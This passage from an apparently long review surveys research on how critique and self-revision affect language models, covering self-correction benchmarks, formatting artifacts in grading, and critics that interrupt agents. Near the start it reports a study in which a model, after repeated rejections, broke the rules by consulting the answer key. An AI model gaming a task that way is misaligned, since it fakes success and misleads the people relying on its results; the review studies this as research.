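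After rejection, the model was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors, whereas a mood ought to carry over to other tasks. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to produce the rule-breaking directly by shifting the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with desperation. This reduced misbehaviour slightly, about as much as a shift in a random direction did. They used small shifts, so the result is weak evidence against a causal role for the pattern. However, measurements of the frustration and desperation patterns just before each opportunity to break the rules did help predict misbehaviour.

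Much of the rule-breaking has a simpler explanation. Seven rejections are evidence that legitimate attempts aren't working, and a model could turn to the answer key for that reason alone. The explanation given in one reply was "I have exhausted all logical approaches." Jhaveri and colleagues cite earlier work in which Gemma performed worse on tasks where it seemed distressed, but a hard task could cause both the distress and the poor performance.

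Training the model towards a joyful persona didn't make it better at using criticism either. The training reduced its frustration under rejection, but the share of planted errors it caught fell from 40.5% to 24.5%. All of these results come from one model.

### A harm that comes from the text itself

Feedback can misdirect a model in a way that the human theory does not cover. When an agent's tool call fails, most systems add the call and the error message to the transcript and ask the agent to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this record made all six models tested more likely to write the same call again. On average, each token (a word or piece of a word) of the failed call became 2.8 times as likely. Among four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

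To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that said nothing about success or failure. This splits the effect in two:

change in log-probability of repeating the call = effect of having the call's text in the transcript + effect of marking it as failed.

The text of the failed call accounted for 83% of the total effect. The models were copying the call they saw, and being told that it had failed wasn't enough to stop them. Telling them not to repeat it didn't help either. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

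Deleting the failed attempt was worse, and multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because it put the agent back in the situation that had produced the mistake. However, the deletion didn't change how often the agent completed its task, so more repetition doesn't necessarily mean worse performance. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Gumaan supplied the failed calls instead of using the models' own mistakes.

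### Why the one-third figure does not carry over

A feedback intervention has to come from an outside agent, so the definition excludes self-refinement loops. Feedback from a separate critic or a test suite is closer to the definition, but the recipient is still not a person, and at least some of the ways feedback harms people have no known machine equivalent. The one-third figure is not a base rate for AI systems, whether they critique themselves or receive outside feedback.

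Papers on AI cite the 1996 meta-analysis for different purposes. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) cites its finding that 38% of effects were harmful when discussing what makes feedback effective. *Feedback by Design* (2026), which studies how people give feedback to chatbots, cites it for the large gains that well-designed feedback can bring. Both findings are about people, so researchers have to test AI agents to learn how often critique harms them.

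The line between self and outsider does matter for models, but not for the same reason as for people. An archer might dismiss her coach's score out of pride, while a model can resist a correction merely because the transcript labels the earlier reasoning as its own. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) examines borderline questions that a model had first got wrong. The model was shown its earlier reasoning, either as its own previous turn or as a quotation from another participant, and then given a short note with the right answer. It corrected itself 23% of the time when the reasoning appeared as its own and 45% when it appeared as someone else's. When the note also explained why the answer was right, the rates rose to 71% and 80%.

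### Testing ideas from learning science on models

Borges and colleagues turned research on human feedback into a framework for language models called FELT, after its four parts: feedback, errors, learner and task. They argue that AI researchers had mostly designed feedback by intuition and treated very different messages as equivalent. FELT sorts the content of feedback into four types, illustrated here with a patch that crashes on an empty file.

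| Content type | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learner status | What is right or wrong in the attempt | The patch fails when the file is empty |
| Goal | The correct answer or a model solution | A working patch |
| Procedural | Instructions for the next attempt | Check the file's length before reading it |
| Peripheral | Background or clarification | Empty files are valid input in this project |

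Ten further dimensions describe how to deliver that content, including how detailed the feedback is, how much of it is new to the recipient, and whether it is positive or negative. Borges and colleagues expected all ten to affect how models respond, but said nobody had yet confirmed this. They left out emotion, motivation and attention to the self because they judged that these did not currently apply to language models. The framework therefore omits the part of feedback intervention theory that best explains why feedback can do harm.

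Later experiments have tested parts of the idea, mostly without using the framework. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) does use it, and studied human learners. In its pilot, varying some of the dimensions, such as the purpose of the feedback and the criteria it applied, produced messages that overlapped heavily with those from other conditions, so the framework's ten dimensions may not all be separate in practice.

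For models, the evidence most clearly supports the idea that feedback helps when it contains information the agent was unlikely to work out alone. On the rubric-graded tasks in *Seq@K*, critiques written without access to the rubric repaired about as many faults as independent retries did, while critiques written with it repaired many more.

*Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models failed to make full use of feedback even when it was informative. The paper compared telling a model only that its answer was wrong with giving it an explanation, written by either the model itself or a stronger model. Both had access to the correct answer when writing the explanations.

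More detailed feedback can also make results worse. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of a set of puzzles with the most helpful feedback and one style of prompt. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Two other models did as well when simply asked to continue from their saved progress as they did with any feedback.

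The effect also depends on the recipient. Vasudev and colleagues report in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) that replacing a generic warning with a task-specific explanation reduced harm for one agent and substantially increased it for another. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) gave small models separate feedback on their calculations, concepts and reading of physics problems. The feedback on reading reduced misreadings in a one-billion-parameter Llama model but increased them in the three-billion-parameter version. The paper's explanation is that feedback aimed at the wrong source of failure can introduce new errors.

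## Before-and-after studies of models revising their own answers

A simple way to test critique is to have a model criticise its own work. Researchers ask the model a question and score its answer. They then show the model its answer, ask it to review and revise it, and score the new version. If the model receives no outside information before revising, the experiment measures intrinsic self-correction.

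Careful studies count the changes in each direction, because a small net change can hide many corrections and many new errors. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, it corrected 122 wrong answers and made 159 right ones wrong. Accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, but the model had changed about one in twenty of its right answers and about a third of its wrong ones.

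A before-and-after study has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the criticism from a luckier second attempt or from scoring errors.

### The dispute of 2023

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced a self-refinement loop called Self-Refine. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts its average gain across tasks at 20%, with only modest gains in mathematics. Self-Refine did best on tasks scored by a judge's preference, such as conversational replies.

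Later that year Huang and colleagues, who coined the term "intrinsic self-correction", found that reviewing their own answers made models' reasoning less accurate when the correct answer was no longer used to decide when to stop revising. The models then changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Both findings can be true, because a judge may reward a rewrite that makes a reply clearer or warmer, whereas an arithmetic answer is either right or wrong.

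### Little change without outside help

Later work has tested tasks between these extremes. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems, including law essays and mathematics, from 11 fields. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. Models had up to five turns and could stop early.

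In self-refinement, the model received no feedback between turns. In guided refinement, it was told which checklist items its last answer had failed. The table gives the percentage of problems passed.

| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 98.2 |
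| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Most models lost between 0 and 2.5 points over repeated self-refinement. Proprietary reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.6. Some did better in particular fields. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, gained 7.8 points on law problems.

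The guided scores show that models can carry out specific corrections, but they provide little evidence of how much a real critic would help. The feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score, so it identified the changes that would raise the score. A real critic has to find the faults itself and may object to things that are fine.

Lee and colleagues also gave models the whole checklist without saying which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without one. This suggests that models often revise poorly because they don't know what to look for. But the researchers generated many of the checklists from reference answers, so a checklist may also give away part of the solution. When models received feedback on only half the items, they fixed those but still struggled with the rest.

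A nearly unchanged score can also mean that the model did little to reconsider its answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first turn. In one third-turn example, it mostly confirmed that its earlier solution was consistent.

Zhang tested more models on simpler questions. The study gave 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, questions from BoolQ, grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and questions about inferring causes from correlations. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 comparisons on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference.

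Performance fell after revision in 39 of 82 comparisons, or 48%, compared with the 38% that Kluger and DeNisi counted in experiments on people. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, though, and some of the losses are tiny. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for instance, went from 1,220 right answers in arithmetic to 1,216.

BoolQ leaves little room for revision to help, because the models for which Zhang gives figures started above 80% accuracy, and any change to a right answer on a yes-or-no question makes it wrong. Zhang also tried five review instructions on the same first answers from 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least. When the instruction pushed harder for a change, the extra revisions broke more answers than they fixed.

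Revising only some answers can avoid part of this damage. Zhang trained classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to ask for a revision. When Qwen2.5-7B revised every answer on BoolQ, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3%, but with the classifier it rose to 86.0%. The method can also miss improvements. On causal inference, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every test set was independent of the training data.

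### People and models on the same second pass

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same tasks and let both revise their answers. On multiple-choice mathematics, people's average score rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the scores of five models changed by −1.4 to +0.5 points. Both also guessed a film's star rating from its review. After revision, people's average squared error fell by 18%, while every model's rose, by 5% to 29%. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also did worse after revising, by 0.42 and 1.07 points.

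In this experiment, Tao and colleagues also compared revision with answering again from scratch, which partly supplies the missing control. In mathematics, revision was no better than a fresh attempt for any of the five models, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was slightly worse. The comparison with people is less even on film ratings, because people's first guesses were worse than the models' and so had more room to improve.

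Tao and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model learns nothing new about the right answer from rereading its own. Rereading adds no outside information, but the extra work may still catch errors, as it can when a person rechecks a long division. Whether rereading helps a model should therefore depend on whether the task lets it do a useful check.

### Tasks that let a model check itself

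Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks with this question in mind. One was the satisfiability problem, in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. A satisfying assignment can be hard to find, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the clauses.

All five models did better on these problems after revising their answers. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

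Stav and colleagues then compared tasks within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two language models rated how easily a solver could verify an answer to each task. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Revision made little difference or lowered scores on tasks such as recommending films, which had low ratings for both verifiability and reasoning.

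Revision also raised scores on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but those gains look different when broken down. The table shows the share of wrong answers that revision corrected and the share of right answers that it made wrong, calculated from Stav and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
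|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5% | 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

Four of the five models replaced more than half of their right answers with wrong ones, yet ended with more right answers overall because they had so few to begin with. Claude Haiku's revisions are close to what unrelated new answers would produce. A new set of answers that was also 11% accurate would correct 11% of the wrong answers and replace 89% of the right ones with wrong ones. On satisfiability, by contrast, Mistral Large corrected half of its wrong answers and changed only 6% of its right answers to wrong ones, so it must have been able to distinguish good assignments from bad ones.

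In Codenames, a word game where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, four of five models scored higher after revising their own clues. The fifth, Claude Haiku, changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

### Frontier models reviewing research decisions

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, October 2026) tests decisions that are much harder to check. It collects 248 cases in which a senior researcher corrected the plan of an AI agent running a scientific project. In one, a small language model scored zero on some coding tests, and the agent planned to switch to a larger model. The researcher kept the small one, and a later check found that the scoring program had never extracted the model's answers.

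Five frontier models chose between an original plan and a corrected one, then reviewed their choice twice. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review and fell to 42.3% after the second.

The first review corrected 422 wrong choices and changed 302 right ones to wrong. These counts are consistent with a total of 2,480 choices, which would mean five models judged every case with the plans in both orders. If that total is right, the review corrected 28% of the wrong choices and reversed 31% of the right ones. Accuracy rose only because the models had started out wrong more often than right.

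When there are two options and accuracy starts below 50%, even random switching raises accuracy. If the models had changed the same number of choices at random, accuracy would have risen to about 45.5%, slightly more than it did. So the gain is not evidence that the models could tell which of their choices were wrong.

The benchmark probably exaggerates how often models switch, because Sun and colleagues kept cases on which the models' choices had varied. The figures therefore don't describe research decisions in general, but they do show that models at this level can still change a large share of their right choices to wrong ones when asked to reconsider.

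### Do weaker models correct more of their own errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 arithmetic problems and asked each to recheck the ones it had got wrong. Li reports that stronger models corrected a smaller share of their errors, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. This pattern would be expected if stronger models make errors that are harder to fix.

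| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Share of errors corrected (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 16.7% (6–35%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 29.1% (22–37%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 26.8% (20–34%) |

Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. About 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, which a second look can catch, while DeepSeek's were mostly misreadings of the problem or faulty logic. However, the models classified their own errors, and nobody checked the labels.

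The evidence for the paradox is weak. DeepSeek corrected five of its 30 errors, and three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. All three models are old, and Stav and colleagues' counts for newer models show no consistent pattern. On satisfiability, the share of errors repaired rose from 50% for Mistral Large, the weakest model, to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest. On the open-ended part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Gemini 3 Pro repaired the lowest share, 9%. Stronger models may correct fewer of their errors on some tasks, but this isn't a general rule.

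Li's design also doesn't measure how often rechecking turns a right answer wrong, because the models rechecked only their wrong answers. A weak model with a high recovery rate might still lose accuracy if it had to recheck all its answers.

When asked whether its solutions were correct, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its errors, yet it corrected 29% of them. It must have fixed many by working through the problem again, without any sign that it could identify the mistake. Asking models to locate the error first lowered the correction rate to 13% for Claude and 15% for GPT-3.5. DeepSeek's rate rose from 17% to 27%, although the paper's summary says this step hurt all three models.

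### Gains from more elaborate refinement

Some recent papers report much larger gains. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had small open models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem. Each solution then went through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and the most common final answer was selected. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method, compared with 29.4% when voting over eight unrefined solutions.

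The critique accounted for only 2.4 points of the 26.2-point gain in accuracy. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique step and kept the rewriting, accuracy was still 55.6%. Across two models and five tests, the critique improved accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons and made no difference in the other. But the differences were small, and several of the tests had only 30 or 40 problems.

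The comparison with plain voting is also uneven. Both methods start from eight solutions, but each refined solution takes 13 calls to the model instead of one. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge this and report the gain per unit of extra computation, but they do not compare their method with voting over as many solutions as the same amount of computation could produce. The experiment shows that refinement with voting can work well, but not that self-criticism is the best use of the computation.

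Wan and colleagues developed Self-Thought, a method in which the model describes the task in general terms, including its variables and constraints, then solves it again using that description. They compared it with Self-Refine and other methods on number puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and competition mathematics. The table shows average accuracy over the five tests after one round.

| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Self-Thought |
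|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 72% |

Self-Refine lowered the average for three of the four models. Its worst result was for DeepSeek-R1 on the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Revision solved another 5% of the puzzles but spoiled 38% by turning correct answers into wrong ones. On the same task, Self-Thought solved another 12% and spoiled 11%.

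These results suggest that a second pass is more useful when the model goes back to the problem than when it comments on its old answer. But the description in Self-Thought can also include the expected answer format, so some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to grade.

### Changed answers and newly readable ones

In much of this research, some of the measured change may come from how answers are formatted. A grading program usually has to find the final answer in a page of reasoning, and it marks the question wrong if it can't find one. The model may have reached its length limit before stating a conclusion, or copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of filling it in. If the revised text then states the correct answer clearly, the revision is counted as a correction, even if the model's answer was the same all along. If the revision is cut off before it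 states an answer, a right answer appears to have become wrong.

Chen and colleagues split the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = net effect of changed answers + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable.

The first term covers questions where the program could read both answers, so it counts only changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The other two terms cover questions where the program could read only one of the two answers. The three terms add up exactly to the total.

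They applied the split to 29 combinations of model and task, using models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest gain was 14.5 points, for the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Newly readable answers accounted for 13.8 of those points, and changed answers for only 0.7.

In 12 of the 29 combinations, at least 5% of the first answers were unreadable. Across those 12, formatting had a larger effect than changed answers, by a median of 5.5 points. But for the two-billion-parameter model, changed answers had the larger effect in arithmetic and on a set of school science questions.

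### How formatting can reverse a result

The four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gained 10.5 points on MMLU with one wording of the review request but lost 1.0 point with a longer one that invited it to work through every option again. The longer wording led to a loss because the revisions ran out of space more often. Changed answers contributed nothing to either the gain or the loss.

The same model lost 6.8 points in arithmetic under an early set of prompts that tended to cut answers short. After Chen and colleagues fixed the prompts, it gained 1.0 point. Changed answers accounted for a loss of 0.3 points with both sets of prompts. A researcher using the first set would have concluded that self-correction harms reasoning, while one using the second would have concluded that it helps slightly.

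The split was less stable for the smallest model. On the science questions, changed answers raised its score by 4.4 points under the old prompts and lowered it by 4.7 under the new ones. Part of that difference may be due to a fault in the original grading program, which sometimes read a stray letter in the reasoning as the chosen option.

### Was the answer already there?

Revision might change an answer while making it readable, so the split alone can't prove that revision only tidied up the text. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text the model had written before and after revision, and forced the model to end each version with a final answer in a readable form, such as a single letter. If revision had only made answers readable, most of its apparent effect should disappear.

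Forcing a readable answer closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the effect of changed answers in the six combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable. The largest gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, and the four-billion-parameter model's gain on MMLU fell from 10.5 to 4.8.

About five points therefore remain in each of those two cases. Revision may have improved some answers that were unreadable at first. The forced ending may also have given the model another small chance to work out the answer. Chen and colleagues leave both explanations open.

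A second, exploratory test added only the phrase "Therefore, my final answer is" to the unreadable first attempts. For the four-billion-parameter model in arithmetic, this produced the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 19% for the full revision. But on MMLU, the revision recovered 56% of such answers and the added phrase 41%. The revision also did better on a test of common sense, so the second pass sometimes did more than finish an incomplete answer.

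### Much larger models

Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Accuracy rose by 8.0 to 27.5 points in the five combinations they could measure. Where the program could read both the original and revised answers, changes had no net effect on accuracy in any of the five. In three, none of these answers changed. In the other two, between 2% and 3% changed, with equal numbers of corrections and new errors.

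The zeros cover only the 51% to 74% of questions in each test for which the program could read both answers. The rest may well be harder, since hard problems need longer reasoning and are more likely to hit the length limit. Revision could have a real effect on those questions, but the split would count it as a formatting effect.

A model that is cut off halfway through its reasoning may not have an answer yet. If so, the second pass gives it more time to reach a first answer. The extra computation helps, but self-criticism may play no part, and a longer limit on the first attempt might have worked as well. Chen and colleagues call these five results exploratory. They relied on a free service with daily limits, which withdrew Hy3 before they had finished.

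### Which earlier results are in doubt?

Large gains from low starting scores are the most suspect. In Zhang's survey, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0% in grade-school arithmetic. Bilal and colleagues measured the same model at 46.4% on MATH500, a considerably harder test, so many of the first arithmetic answers were probably incomplete or unreadable. Zhang checked whether each record was readable for only two models, and Llama wasn't one of them. Qwen2.5-1.5B's jump from 29.4% to 58.0% is worth checking the same way.

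Some reports of harm are just as doubtful. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, o3-mini's accuracy on the Game of 24 fell from 87% to zero with a method that has the model write a checklist and revise its answer against it. A model that can solve most of the puzzles is unlikely to turn every correct answer into a wrong one by revising it. More likely, the revised answers were no longer in the format the grader expected.

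Chen and colleagues also repeated a published method that tells the model to keep its answer if it is confident and otherwise to update it. In the original report, GPT-3.5 improved from 74.9% to 78.5% on arithmetic when a further step settled disagreements between the first and second answers. The same prompts produced no gain on two Qwen3.5 models, and the larger model fell from 89.5% to 88.2%. Changed answers had almost no net effect. The small losses came from formatting, because the method marks the final answer with a symbol that Qwen also uses for headings. This doesn't show that the original gain was an artifact, because OpenAI has withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 that produced it, so the original result can't be retested.

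It also does not account for the losses that Huang and colleagues found in 2023, because Chen and colleagues used different models and prompts. Even after the split, changed answers lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points in five of six tests of the two smallest Qwen models. Models with four billion parameters or more changed few of their readable answers on most question sets, so revision could do little good or harm there. They did improve some answers to short factual questions, where changed answers raised the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.0 points.

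The experiments least exposed to the problem mostly found small effects. Tao and colleagues required answers in a strict machine-readable format, and no model's score changed by more than 1.4 points in their mathematics test. Lee and colleagues used a language model to mark whole answers against a checklist, so their scores didn't depend on finding one number or letter, and no model gained more than 2.6 points from unaided revision. In Sun and colleagues' test, each model only had to pick one of two plans. The models changed many of their answers, but they switched from right to wrong slightly more often than they would have by making the same number of switches at random.

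## Trials that run the same agent with and without a critic

Trials that run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a critic have the control group that before-and-after studies lack. Recent results range from losses of more than 30 percentage points to gains of more than 30.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, as a critic to predict whether an agent was about to fail. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of assigning a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that ended in failure than to a randomly chosen one that ended in success. Guessing would give 50%.

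They then let the critic interrupt three agents during their tasks. When the predicted risk passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a short warning. They tested both methods with the critic's raw probabilities and with statistically adjusted ones, which makes four conditions.

HotPotQA has questions that require facts from more than one article, GAIA has varied problems for an assistant that can use tools, and ALFWorld has household chores in a text-based game. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

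| Benchmark | Agent | Without critic | With critic, across conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.0 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
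| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 (undoing only) | 14.7 | 15.0 to 15.8 |

MiniMax lost at least 26 points on HotPotQA and at least 30 on GAIA, losses far too large to be chance. GLM's changes on HotPotQA could be chance, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more there. GAIA contributed just 30 tasks, and only differences of about 12 points or more could be reliably detected on it, so the losses for Qwen and GLM there are uncertain.

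The agents improved only on ALFWorld, where they failed more than 85% of tasks without help. The largest gain was 2.8 points, or 17 more successes in 606 runs. Vasudev and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.014 for this gain, but it was the best of four conditions. If that p-value is uncorrected, like those in their tables, correcting for four comparisons raises it to about 0.056. Every ALFWorld condition in the tables beat its baseline, so a small benefit is plausible. Vasudev and colleagues treat the result as showing the direction of the effect but not its precise size.

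### Did the critic's settings cause the harm?

Raising or lowering the alarm threshold didn't help. On HotPotQA, Qwen scored between 43% and 54% at six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 57% without the critic. Much of the variation among the six scores is probably noise, because they didn't rise or fall steadily with the threshold.

A high AUROC is also a poor guide to how often a critic will interrupt, because it measures only whether the critic ranks failures above successes. A critic could rank every case correctly and still score all of them above the interruption threshold. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen received three or more interruptions on 78 tasks, although it failed only 42 without the critic. Interruption turned 7 of those failures into successes and 11 of the 58 successes into failures. That gives *r* = 0.17, *h* = 0.19 and a threshold failure rate of 0.53, above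 the agent's actual rate of 0.42.

Adjusting the probabilities reduced interruptions of GLM from 2.5 per task to 0.7, but hardly changed the number for MiniMax. Vasudev and colleagues give this as one reason GLM escaped serious harm, but their own results are evidence against it. When the system undid actions, GLM scored 70.3% with 2.5 interruptions per task and 68.7% with 0.7, so it coped well even when interrupted often. How an agent responds to interruptions seems to matter more than how many it receives.

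Making the critic bigger didn't improve its predictions with this training data. Four versions with 14 billion parameters had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93, no better than the small one. Only the small critic ever interrupted an agent, so it's still unknown whether a much stronger critic would do less damage.

The task-specific explanations that the agent's own model wrote raised Qwen's score on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, which was still below its baseline, but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. These explanations contained more information than the generic warning, but the template in Vasudev and colleagues' appendix is also more forceful. It opens with "STOP" and includes the predicted chance of failure and a request for a different approach. The forceful wording, rather than the added detail, may have lowered MiniMax's score.

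In one test, the system interrupted Qwen at random moments, at the same rate as the critic, and the agent scored 49%. It scored 51% when the critic chose the moments and 57% with no interruptions. Although the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, its timing beat random timing by only about two points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

### Interrupting an agent that already has the answer

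Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, on tasks the agent would otherwise have solved at once. One question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. Qwen immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted, so the agent began a search, which set off another alarm. After 18 steps the agent had used up its budget without submitting an answer.

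MiniMax often failed this way. The share of HotPotQA tasks on which it gave no answer rose from 3% to 46%. Much of its collapse may therefore depend on the step limit. A system that saved the agent's first answer and submitted it when the steps ran out might have avoided much of the loss.

Delaying interruptions is a simpler remedy, but how well it works depends on the task. On HotPotQA, allowing interruptions only after step 5 brought Qwen to 53%, about as good as the best threshold. On ALFWorld, a similar delay eliminated the benefit. Qwen completed 5.8% of tasks unaided, 5.8% with late warnings, and 4.3% with late undoing.

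### Interruption compared with choosing between finished runs

These interruptions would have been only slightly useful even with perfect prediction of which runs would fail. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the best possible result by counting interruptions only on runs that would have failed. They compared this with running the agent twice and always picking the better result. The table shows each method's gain on HotPotQA in percentage points, with the share of failures it turned into successes in brackets.

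| Agent | Failure rate without critic | Gain from perfect failure prediction | Gain from perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43.0% | 7.7 points (18% of failures) | 11.0 points (26% of failures) |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.7% | 4.7 points (16% of failures) | 6.7 points (23% of failures) |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36.0% | 4.0 points (11% of failures) | 11.0 points (31% of failures) |

With perfect prediction, no interruption spoils a success, so the gain is *f·r*. Even so, interrupting these agents with a warning or a step back rescued at most 18% of failures, while a second run from the start rescued at least 23%.

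But the second run uses as much compute as the first, and nobody has a perfect way to choose between them. When Vasudev and colleagues had their critic choose between a successful and an unsuccessful run of the same task, it picked the successful one in 9 of 19 cases. Nineteen cases are too few to measure the critic's skill, but the result gives no reason to expect gains close to those in the last column.

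The better argument for selection is that bad judgment does less harm there. Picking at random does no harm on average, but the test on Qwen showed that interrupting at random can. Vasudev and colleagues recommend selection whenever *h* is larger than *r*, because interruption then helps only an agent that fails more than half its tasks.

### What a 50-task pilot can reveal

Vasudev and colleagues propose testing any critic before switching it on. A developer would run 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, measure *f*, *r* and *h*, and use the critic only if the failure rate is safely above the threshold.

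In their pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, *f* was 0.89, *r* was 0.12 and *h* was 0.56. Recoveries should add 0.89 × 0.12, or 10.7 points, and disruptions should subtract 0.11 × 0.56, or 6.2 points, for a predicted gain of 4.5 points. The measured gain was 4.7 points. At these values of *r* and *h*, the threshold for *f* is 0.82.

The two results can differ only through rounding, because the formula is an identity and all the numbers come from the same runs. Their close match is therefore not evidence that the method can predict anything. Testing that requires comparing the pilot's estimate with results on more tasks. Across all 202 ALFWorld tasks, the gains in the main conditions were between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The pilot's estimate was in the right direction but too large.

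The pilot's figures fit 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each) with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen nearly one time in four. The disruption rate would be calculated from only about 16 successes. Some disruptions may also come from the ordinary variation between runs described earlier. Running the agent twice without the critic would show how many results change anyway, but the proposed procedure doesn't include this.

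Rates measured elsewhere can't replace a pilot. Vasudev and colleagues didn't test whether rates from one kind of task apply to another, and expect that they often won't. Their appendix also lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax across HotPotQA and GAIA. Those counts would leave its success rate almost unchanged, which is inconsistent with losses of 26 points or more.

The fifty-task pilot is still worth running because it would almost certainly reveal a loss as large as MiniMax's. It can't distinguish a gain of two or three points from no effect, so a developer who needs to know whether a critic helps slightly has to run a much larger trial.

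### Can a weaker model's critique help a stronger one?

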